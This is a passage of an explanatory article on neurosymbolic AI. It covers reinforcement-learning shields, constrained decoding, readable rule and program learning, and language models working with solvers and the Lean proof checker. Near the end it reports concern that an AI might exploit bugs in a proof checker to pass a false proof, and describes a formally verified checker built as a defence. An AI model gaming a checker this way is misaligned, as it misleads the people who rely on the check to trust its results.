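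The one-step shield also had few violations on this map, but its agent never learned to reach the destination. On a smaller map, where the car sometimes repeated its last move regardless of the action the agent chose, agents with either kind of shield reached the destination. The new method had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield on that map, or 98% fewer with estimates trained beforehand.

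Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct, the sensors make no errors and someone has already defined the behaviours. Their shield does not need a model, but it relies on a learned estimate of safety, so it lacks the certainty of a classical shield.

### Safety limits and freedom of action

Classical shields enforce absolute rules and never interfere with an agent that would have followed them anyway. If some risk is unavoidable, a specification can instead set a limit, for example a crash probability of at most 0.05. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep to such a limit and also never interfere with an agent that would have kept to it anyway.

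Their proof uses an example in which the probability of failure may not exceed 0.5. The agent is sent to one of two places with equal probability, and each offers a safe action and one that always leads to failure. An agent that takes the bad action in only one place fails half the time, which the limit allows, while an agent that takes it in both always fails. A shield acts only on the place the agent has reached. If it permits the bad action in both places, the second agent exceeds the limit. If it blocks the action in either place, it interferes with an agent that takes the bad action only there and was therefore within the limit.

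The practical question is how much freedom a safe shield can leave. Heck and colleagues tested several shields on a simulated delivery drone that pursued its reward without regard to safety. The limit was a failure probability of 0.2:

| Shield | Failure probability | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | all |
| Classical | 0 | 21% |
| Earlier probabilistic shield | 0.24 | all |
| New shield, built while running | 0.16 | 54% |
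| New shield, built from recorded runs | 0.20 | 66% |

The earlier probabilistic shield evaluated each action separately, so it did not account for risk that builds up over several actions. In a task about managing a device's battery, it left the failure probability at 0.48 when the limit was 0.01. The new shields keep track of what has happened so far, and permit more actions only after checking that the worst permitted behaviour still meets the limit. Their guarantee requires a complete model of the environment with correct probabilities, which is available for few real environments.

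### Checking text while a model writes it

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. In constrained generation, a checker sets a token's probability to zero if no valid text could follow it. The model then chooses among the remaining tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to total 1.

The checker often uses a grammar, which defines the permitted structure of, say, a database query. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a practical complication. A grammar works with complete units such as names and operators, but a model's token may contain part of a unit or several units at once, so the checker has to work out which units a fragment could still become.

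A grammar cannot express every useful rule. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ChopChop*, check meaning as well as form. In their introductory example, a model has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. It has written "1+2", and its two favourite next tokens are "+" and "2":

1. ChopChop constructs a compact description of all the programs that could begin with each continuation.
2. It removes every program that contains an even number, and then every program with an odd total.
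3. It checks whether any program remains. After "1+2+" none does, because the 2 is now a finished even number. After "1+22" some do, such as 1+221.
4. It therefore blocks "+" and allows "2".

The same procedure can require that code in a subset of the TypeScript language uses data types consistently, or that a new program is equivalent to a reference program under a given set of rewriting rules. In both cases, models using ChopChop met the requirement more often than unconstrained models or models constrained only by a grammar.

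### How constraints distort a model's choices

Blocking tokens one at a time can change the relative probabilities a model gives to valid answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows this with strings of five binary digits. The rule is that a string starting with 0 may continue only with 0, so the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. If a model gives all strings equal probability, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17 under the rule.

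Instead, it samples 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, since both can lead to a valid string. After a 0, the checker allows only more 0s. The string 00000 therefore gets a probability of 1/2, and each of the other valid strings gets 1/32.

*AdapTrack* (2025) states that a constraint should ideally not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid texts. A semantic probabilistic layer achieves this by adding up the probabilities of all valid outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that the equivalent calculation is generally impractical for a language model, because it would have to cover every valid continuation of the text.

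The distortion adds up over a text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the total is the sum of −ln α over the steps, averaged over texts, where α is the share of probability that the model gives to valid tokens at each step. In the binary example, α is 1/2 at each of the four steps after a 0, so half the texts contribute 4 × 0.69 and the other half contribute nothing, for an average of 1.39. Some distortion is unavoidable because even the ideal solution has to remove the invalid strings, but that accounts for only ln(32/17) ≈ 0.63.

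Constraining the output does the most harm when the model would naturally write something else. If it tends to begin with an explanation and the format requires an opening bracket, α is close to zero at the first step. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes using a draft to guide the constrained answer. *GrammarRL* applies the grammar during training and rewards the model for the quality of its complete answers.

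Whether constraints improve answers depends on how well they fit the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes what a model tends to write, what the task requires and what the constraint permits. When the constraint matched the task, it helped the small model Gemma-2-2B more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B, probably because small models make more mistakes that a checker can prevent. A mismatched constraint can rule out correct answers, as when a checker for an old version of a programming language blocks a program that uses newer features.

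### What a guarantee depends on

All of these guarantees are conditional. The most obvious condition for the car is that the network reads the traffic light correctly. Suppose the light is red but low sun washes out the image, and the network reports a red light with a probability of only 0.1. The shield then considers going safe with a probability of 0.9:

| Actual light | Reported probability of red | "Go" before shielding | "Go" after shielding |
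|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| red | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

A classical shield would round 0.1 to "no red light" and let "go" through unchanged. In both designs, the rule is correct and the shield applies it correctly. But if the network misses 1% of red lights, the car could run up to 100 of every 10,000, no matter what anyone has proved about the rule. Reasoning shortcuts can cause the same failure, possibly every time the affected object appears.

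Another condition is that the environment behaves as its model describes. If the water tank's inlet delivered 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues do not require the shield to prevent this. Once the environment departs from its model, the game counts as won and the shield has no basis for blocking any action.

The specification may also fail to capture what its author wanted. A shield that enforces "stop whenever the light ahead is red" would stop a car that is halfway across a junction when the light changes, leaving it in the path of crossing traffic, even though the system would pass any formal check against that rule. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a system worse. The one-step shield in LogiCity shows that an agent can break few rules and still be useless.

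When a full guarantee isn't possible, Marra and colleagues suggest proving limits on the probability of failure, certifying individual components, or giving guarantees for specified operating conditions. They consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees for the components extend to the whole system. Chiatti and colleagues rank assurances on a scale, with layers that exclude forbidden outputs in the middle, below systems that are verified by design.

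### Shields and rule layers in audits

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, propose using rule layers and shields to audit AI in areas such as medicine, finance and transport. They argue that current standards, including the risk-management framework of the US standards institute NIST, mostly check whether an organisation has the right procedures and not whether its system's decisions are correct. They want auditable systems to support three activities:

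- Verification means proving that a system obeys a rule. Tools that prove properties of neural networks directly already exist, but they scale poorly to large models.
- Traceability means keeping a record of the facts and rules behind each decision.
- Correction means changing behaviour without retraining, for instance by updating a rule when a regulation changes or by having a shield override an unsafe action.

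For the car, a shield could record the reported probability of a red light, the action the agent proposed, the rule that applied and the action the car took. An auditor could then count how often the shield intervened and check that it applied the rule each time.

Guo and colleagues also list safety among the goals of auditing, and define it as a guarantee that the system cannot reach a catastrophic state, whatever inputs it receives. A shield cannot provide this guarantee because it relies on the network to interpret each input correctly. Its log relies on the network too. If the network misses a red light, the log records a clear road and a permitted action, so auditors would also have to compare a sample of entries with video of the road.

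## Learning rules and programs that people can read

A shield makes a network that nobody can read follow rules that people wrote. Other researchers try to learn the rules or programs from data, so that the trained model is a text that a person can in principle read in full.

The classic method for learning readable rules is inductive logic programming, which looks for if–then rules that imply every positive example and no negative one. Under this requirement, a single mislabelled example can prevent the system from finding the intended rules.

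### Learning rules by gradient descent

Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, turned this search into a form of neural-network training. One task for their system, ∂ILP, was to learn what an even number is:

1. The system receives basic facts about the numbers 0 to 10, namely which number is zero and which number follows which. It also gets a list of the even numbers and a list of the others.
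2. A person writes a template that limits the form of the rules, and the system generates every candidate rule that fits it.
3. Each candidate gets a trainable weight, and the system converts the weights into probabilities.
4. The system applies the candidates to the facts repeatedly, which gives every statement, such as "4 is even", a degree of truth between 0 and 1.
5. Training compares these values with the labels and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.
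6. After training, a person reads off the rules with the highest weights.

To see how the weights change, suppose there are only two candidate rules, "the number after an even number is even" and "the number two after an even number is even", each with a probability of 0.5. Since 0 is even, the first rule makes "1 is even" true to degree 0.5. That statement is labeled false, so training lowers the rule's weight. The second rule makes "2 is even" true to degree 0.5, and training raises its weight because that statement is labeled true.

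∂ILP found this program (with "even" in place of its placeholder name):

```
even(X)    ← zero(X)
even(X)    ← even(Y) ∧ pred(Y, X)
pred(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z) ∧ succ(Z, Y)
```

Here succ(X, Z) means that Z is the number after X. The system invented "pred" during training, and a reader has to work out that it means "Y is X plus 2". This is easy to get wrong. Evans and Grefenstette describe a similar program for multiples of 3 and write that an invented relation holds if X is three greater than Y, but in the rules they print, Y is three greater than X.

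That second program has four rules. ∂ILP learned it from the numbers 0 to 6, and the program works for numbers of any size. Evans and Grefenstette cite a blogger's neural network that learned a related task from the numbers 100 to 1024 and failed on smaller numbers in every run. The comparison favors ∂ILP, because it had facts about counting and a suitable template. It can also express only general rules, so it could not memorize individual numbers.

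Training often fails, however. Only 10% of random starting weights led to a correct program for multiples of 3, and 48.5% did for even numbers. Evans and Grefenstette recommend training many times and keeping the run with the lowest training error. The method does tolerate some wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, the error stayed at or near zero on five of six tasks. Its main limitation is memory use, which restricted the experiments to small sets of facts and to relations between at most two things.

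Newer systems need less help from a template. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) introduces a system that gives each possible condition in a rule three weights: one for including it, one for including its negation and one for leaving it out. When the system learned what a grandparent is, these weights converged on four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. On artificial data with wrong labels, ANDRE recovered 9 of 14 correct rules. Sharifi and colleagues note that it suits fairly shallow rules and may struggle with deeply nested ones.

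### Mining rules from a knowledge graph

AnyBURL works on a much larger scale and uses no neural network. It learns rules that predict missing links in a knowledge graph, as Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, explain with an example about languages:

1. The program follows random paths through the graph. One path might show that Bob speaks Dutch, that he lives in the Netherlands, and that Dutch is spoken there.
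2. It replaces the names with variables, which turns the path into a general rule: speaks(A, L) ← livesIn(A, C) ∧ isSpokenIn(L, C). A person speaks a language if they live in a country where people speak it.
3. It tests the rule on a sample of cases. If the rule predicts 100 facts and 80 of them are in the graph, its confidence is 0.8.
4. To answer a question such as "What does Alice speak?", it finds every rule that suggests an answer and gives each answer the confidence of the best rule behind it.

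Each prediction therefore comes with a rule that a person can check. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) gives an example from a medical graph, where AnyBURL learned that a drug associated with granuloma is also related to hypertension. Anyone can read this rule, but it describes a pattern in the data without giving a medical reason for it.

*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) found AnyBURL more accurate than most competing vector-based methods. On the medical graph, AnyBURL did about as well as DistMult, an established vector-based method. Using readable rules therefore does not have to reduce accuracy on this kind of task.

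They can cost readability, though, because AnyBURL often learns millions of them. Eiter and colleagues let it run for an hour on several standard graphs and then kept only about one rule in a thousand, choosing the rules that correctly predicted the most known facts. The score is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5:

| Graph | All rules (approximate) | Score | Rules kept | Score |
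|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR (English words) | 70,000 | 0.50 | 64 | 0.42 |
| YAGO3-10 (people and places) | 2.7 million | 0.57 | 2,742 | 0.46 |
| CoDEx-M (general knowledge) | 4.9 million | 0.32 | 4,954 | 0.26 |
| FB15k-237 (general knowledge) | 6 million | 0.33 | 5,338 | 0.20 |

On WN18RR, 64 rules achieve more than four fifths of the full score, and a person could read them in one short sitting. But on FB15k-237, more than 5,000 rules achieve only three fifths of the full score.

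Pruning works much better than stopping the program early. The first 2,700 or so rules that AnyBURL found on YAGO3-10 scored 0.06, while the same number chosen from the full set scored 0.46. Keeping only the rules that are most often right when they apply also works badly. On WN18RR, the top 1% of rules by a measure of this kind ranked answers almost perfectly where they applied, but they covered only 6% of the questions. Someone who reads only a system's most reliable rules may therefore learn very little about how it usually reaches its answers.

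### Searching for programs

A program can combine many kinds of operation, so there are far too many candidates to give each one a weight. A neural network can help by suggesting where to look. Suppose the task is to find a program that turns the list 4, 1, 3 into 6, 8 and the list 5, 2 into 10:

1. A person defines a small programming language, say with 20 operations on lists.
2. A network looks at the examples and estimates how likely each operation is to appear in the program.
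3. The search builds programs from the likeliest operations first and runs each one on the examples.
4. It stops when a program gets every example right, here "sort, drop the first number, double the rest".

With 20 operations to choose from, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible three-step programs. If the network narrows the choice to four operations, only 4³ = 64 remain. A bad suggestion slows the search but does not affect whether a program passes the examples, so people can trust that check without understanding the network. There may still be too few examples to identify the intended program. Chiatti and colleagues call the general approach neuro-guided search and count AlphaProof among its successes.

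The same idea applies to an agent's policy, the part that chooses its actions. A program-like policy for the car might read "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, brake; otherwise, if the car ahead is less than two seconds away, slow down; otherwise, keep going". There is no list of correct actions to test against, so the search can score each program by the reward it earns or by how closely it imitates a network that already drives well.

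In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) present AlexNot, a test of how far search can get without a neural network. They used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and there are too few examples for ordinary neural-network training.

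AlexNot searches for a program that compresses the examples, meaning a short program that reproduces them with few errors. Its evolutionary search keeps promising programs, varies them and tries again. Hand-written pattern detectors steer the search using basic ideas such as movement and counting. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, so the whole set would cost less than half a cent.

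Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores in the 2025 contest, which ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the test, lists as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. But the contest used private puzzles, while developers can study the public ones as they design a system. Neural systems have also improved enormously since then. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reported a much higher score in February for a language model that writes and runs code, and ARC Prize's *Results* show several models above 90% by November:

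| System | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24.03% | private |
| AlexNot and NVARC combined | 31.53% | contest leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 4.6 writing code (Symbolica) | 85.28% | public |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize leaderboard |

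According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), both leaderboards use a third set of 120 puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 13% and 96% is large. AlexNot's strengths are its low price and solutions in which a person can read every step. Case and Danger present it as a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. The combined score supports their view that the two approaches complement each other, though NVARC alone was scored on different puzzles.

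### World models with readable rules

An agent can plan with a world model, which predicts what each action will do. A neural world model's predictions are vectors that people cannot read. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model whose predictions are expressed in named concepts, such as "the agent is in this square" or "there is lava in that one".

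In this model, a learned neural network converts an image of a simple game into concepts, and hand-written rules calculate what happens next. For example, an agent that moves right ends up in the next square unless there is a wall. Training uses these rules and a few yes-or-no labels for each whole game, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The system plans from the first image by adjusting its actions until the rules predict success.

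Andreoni and colleagues compared it with LeWorldModel, a neural world model that has to learn the dynamics of the game. The figures are percentages of test games in which the agent reached its goal:

| Game | Readable rules | Neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, with a button that opens the door | 100 | 37.8 |
| Two rooms with lava, and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9 | 7.2 |
| Sliding on ice between rocks | 100 | 69.1 |
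| The same, with no more moves than the shortest solution | 100 | 3.6 |

The second row tests behaviour in new conditions. Neither model had trained with the moving door, but the researchers gave the symbolic model new rules for it, while the neural model could not detect that the door had changed. The result shows how easy it is to update readable rules, not that the symbolic model detected the change. In other respects, the comparison favoured the neural model, which received rewards at every step and a new image after every five actions.

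The two systems recognized objects equally well in single images, and the difference between them came from predicting future steps. In the two-room game, the neural model's score for the positions of moving things fell from 1.00 to 0.86 over 40 predicted steps because small errors accumulated, while the symbolic model's score stayed at 1.00. If one of the symbolic model's plans fails, a person can also read through the predicted steps and find the one that went wrong.

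These results depend on small, fully visible worlds with no randomness, whose rules someone can write down in full. They also depend on training details. When the researchers switched to another kind of fuzzy logic, the concept score in the two-room game dropped from 1.00 to 0.18.

### When the text is too long to read

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable, since a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He distinguishes several meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts makes sense alone. A model with thousands of simple parts can be decomposable but too large to be simulatable.

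AnyBURL learns 6 million rules for FB15k-237. At ten seconds per rule, reading them all would take one person more than eight years of eight-hour working days. Eiter and colleagues say that no expert can realistically review rule sets of this size.

People can understand a single answer from a symbolic model without reading the whole model. A decision tree with 20 levels may have over a million endpoints, but each decision passes through only 20 tests. AnyBURL's answer about Alice depends on only one rule. But reading the rules behind one answer is not enough to predict what the system will do in a case nobody has tried, or to confirm that it contains no harmful rule. There are three ways to deal with a model's length for those purposes.

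One way to keep a model readable is to limit its size. In the pruning experiment, how well this worked depended on the task, since 64 rules were nearly enough for one graph but 5,000 were not enough for another. The experiment measured only accuracy, not how well people understand 64 rules.

Another approach is to divide the model into named modules, each with its own purpose. For example, when ∂ILP learned multiples of 5, it reused the relations "plus 3" and "plus 2" from its earlier program, so the new program needed only three rules. But readers have to remember each new name. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tested how well people could use written rules, for instance to work out a system's answer. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did. Evans and Grefenstette concede that large programs with many invented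 relations are less readable, but maintain that even these are easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

The third is to have a computer check what was learned. The program for even numbers accepts 0, any number that is two more than a number it already accepts, and no others, so it is right for every whole number. Proof software can check such arguments for programs that are too long for people to check. For knowledge graphs, Chiatti and colleagues suggest automatically removing predicted links that violate known constraints, such as which types of things a relation can connect. Automated checking is probably the best answer to Lipton when someone can state exactly what the model must do, but it doesn't help a person who wants to find out what a model has learned without knowing what to look for.

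### When the readable program is a copy

Many readable models imitate a neural network. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) trains a network first, uses it to label a large amount of new data, and trains a decision tree on those labels. The tree may perform slightly worse than the network, but people can follow how it reaches its decisions.

The errors in a readable copy of a network have different effects depending on which of the two makes the decisions. Suppose a network stops a car correctly for red lights and pedestrians, and 1% of the images show a pedestrian but no red light. A copy with the single rule "stop if there is a red light" agrees with the network 99% of the time. If the copy controls the car, the rule explains the car's decisions faithfully, but the car doesn't stop for pedestrians when there is no red light. If the network controls the car and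 the copy only explains it, the car is safe, but an engineer who reads the rule will wrongly conclude that the network ignores pedestrians. Anything proved about the copy also might not hold for the network.

Small differences can also add up when a policy copied from a neural network acts step by step. If the copy differs from the network in 1% of decisions, independently, the chance of at least one difference in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single different turn can take a car somewhere the network never went during training, where nobody has compared the two policies.

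Even rule learners such as ANDRE involve a step of this kind. The trained model computes with weights, but people read the rule produced by rounding them. If a condition has a 0.55 probability of being included, the printed rule includes it without showing the uncertainty. AnyBURL's pruned lists avoid this problem because the rules left after pruning make the predictions themselves.

In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) train the network from the start to behave like a small decision tree, so that a short tree describes it well. Where no single small tree fits, they use separate trees for different situations that people define in advance, which for the car might be motorways and city streets. The tree still only approximates the network, so it could miss the pedestrian in the same way, and someone would have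 to check the cases where the two disagree.

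## Language models paired with solvers and proof checkers

A language model can write a program or set of formulas for each question, and a solver or interpreter can then compute the answer. A person who reads the program sees exactly what the computer ran, rather than an approximate copy of a network. But the answer is only useful if the program correctly represents the user's question.

### From a question to an answer and back

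The basic pipeline has four steps:

1. A user asks a question in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates the facts, the rules and the question into logic or code.
3. A solver or interpreter computes the result.
4. The language model puts the result into words.

In 2023, Logic-LM used this pipeline for logic problems. The same year, a ChatGPT extension sent questions such as how far Chicago is from Tokyo to Wolfram Alpha, which looks up or calculates the answers. Belle and Marcus describe both, along with a 2017 system that translated probability problems into logic programs. Newer systems run the steps in a loop. In ReAct, the example Chiatti and colleagues use, the model generates reasoning in words, calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step.

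The benefit comes from step 3. Marra and colleagues point out that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, which no person could work through. Steps 2 and 4 still depend on a neural network, and an error in either can make the final answer wrong even when the calculation is correct.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

Suppose a traffic code contains the rule "an ambulance may pass a red light only if its siren is on". An ambulance has its siren on. May it pass the light? The rule doesn't settle this, because there may be other conditions, such as an empty junction. But "only if" is easy to mistranslate as "if":

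| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | may pass ⇒ siren | siren ⇒ may pass |
| Fact | siren | siren |
| Solver's result | neither "may pass" nor its opposite follows | "may pass" follows |
| Answer in words | The rule does not say | Yes, because the siren is on |

The solver works correctly in both columns. Even with the wrong translation, a user who asks for an explanation gets a rule, a fact and a valid derivation.

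Step 4 can fail too. With the correct translation, the solver finds that "may pass" does not follow. If the language model turns this into "no, it may not pass", the answer is wrong again, because the rule doesn't forbid passing either.

A mistranslation resembles a reasoning shortcut in that valid reasoning starts from symbols with the wrong meaning. It is easier to find because it is in a line of text rather than in a network's weights. Even someone who can't read logic can judge a test case, such as an ambulance that has its siren on but no permission to pass. The original rule allows for this case, and the mistranslated rule excludes it. The solver alone will reject a formula with a missing bracket but won't detect that a well-formed formula means the wrong thing.

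Translation errors also accumulate. If a model has an independent 95% chance of translating each sentence correctly, it translates a ten-sentence problem without error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If any mistranslation spoils the answer, a model that reasons directly in words and is right 70% of the time would do better. The pipeline is most useful for long deductions from a few premises.

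### How reliable the translations are

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its system for finding proofs, on mathematics problems that a language model had translated into the formal language Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the translator succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined what this code establishes. Of 290 theorems that came with code, he counts around 38, or about one in eight, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The problem in these cases is omission more than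 mistranslation, and Buzzard stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code covered these theorems. The presence of Lean code therefore does not show that Lean has checked a paper's main result.

The papers without Lean code show what the same developer's AI can do in ordinary mathematical prose. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of these roughly 400 papers, less than 1%, because of a sign error. That rate leaves out any errors nobody had noticed yet, and it can't be fairly compared with the results for the 38 theorems, because an incomplete formalization is not a false result.

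These papers weaken an older argument for solvers. Belle and Marcus cite 2025 studies in which language models struggled to carry out long procedures, and conclude that logical reasoning needs a separate solver. Models have since written research mathematics in prose, most of it correct as far as anyone knows. The stronger argument now is that a formal proof lets people confirm a result without trusting the model.

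Using tools also introduces errors. Belle and Marcus report that 2023 tests of ChatGPT with external software had mixed results, partly because the model could not reliably use the software correctly. Chiatti and colleagues consider even current systems brittle at choosing tools and using the results. In a long task, one wrong early choice can cause errors in every later step.

### Proof search with a checker

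In a proof system such as Lean, a checker can test every step that a neural network suggests. AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe, searches for proofs in this way:

1. Lean provides the current state of the proof, meaning the facts established so far and the goals that remain.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters reads this state. It proposes several tactics, which are small programs that advance the proof, and estimates how many more the proof will need.
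3. Lean tries to run each tactic. If a tactic works, the result is a new state.
4. A search program uses the network's estimates to decide which states to explore further.
5. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel, the small core program that decides what counts as a proof, verifies the result.

Hubert and colleagues show the tactic `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, from a classic proof that there is a prime number larger than any given n. It defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. For n = 4, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. Lean accepts this definition immediately, but later tactics still have to prove that p is larger than n. This is true because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1.

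During training, AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into two goals that need three and five tactics, only the longer branch counts, so the score is −5.

AlphaProof trained first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then practised on about 80 million formal statements, which the translator had produced from about a million problems. It tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean verified. Mistranslated problems were still valid exercises, so they did no harm in training. The test problems had to keep their original meaning, so people translated them by hand.

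At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the two together earned a silver medallist's score. They needed days of computation, far longer than the human contestants had. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof first generated many variants of each problem and trained on them. On two test collections, this training raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points compared with a 12-hour search on one of Google's AI chips.

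Chiatti and colleagues rate AlphaProof's output as transparent but its decisions as opaque. A reader can follow the finished proof about primes, but it doesn't explain why the network produced n! + 1. Control is also one-sided, because a user can give AlphaProof an intermediate result to build on but can't get an explanation for the ones it proposes.

Later models work on a much larger scale. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this was the last open item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. The model followed a 1995 account of the known proof, so its achievement was to translate a very long argument into Lean. Translating a proof is safer than translating only the setup of a problem, because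 Lean rejects any step that does not follow. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement of the theorem matches the original.

### What a certificate covers

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a generalization to related functions.

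A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The certificate answers four questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any such proof:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what it should? | It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it |
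| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs confirmed an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

The first question is the one that computers can't answer alone. Buzzard gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
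```

The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had written "there exist" instead of "for all", the example 1³ + 1³ ≠ 1³ would prove the statement, and every checker would accept the proof.

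People had to read little code to check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it. The statements of other theorems are harder to check. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the key ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

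The fourth question became more urgent in 2026, when AI models turned out to be good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that people worried an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked, but he still built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

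Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. They confirmed, among other things, that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, since an author could otherwise add the desired conclusion as an axiom. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that version too, and six checkers accepted it.

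### Certain but not yet understood

The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not why. Alpöge released no readable paper with the code. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At ten seconds per line, reading the original code would take one person more than 23 years of eight-hour working days.

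The 76,000-line version would take about five weeks at that pace, but short code isn't necessarily clear. Sernau and his colleagues also made an edition for reading that is about four times as long.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. In outline, a very hard estimate puts a bound on certain sums over prime numbers, and the hypothesis follows from this bound in two better-understood steps. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them, and it lists what remains to be written. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

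A person can inspect any step of the proof but can't work through the whole, so in Lipton's terms it is decomposable but not simulatable. It is also completely faithful, because people can read the same text that the checkers accepted. So a system can provide the traceable steps and faithful record that advocates of neurosymbolic AI demand and still leave experts unable to explain the result.

The certificate establishes that the theorem is true, which is enough for many purposes, such as using the theorem in other proofs. But it doesn't show which ideas make the argument work, and anyone who wants to adapt the argument to a new problem needs to know that.

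### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. For example, the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

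The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Such tests can never cover everything, since there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how the project turned them into proofs:

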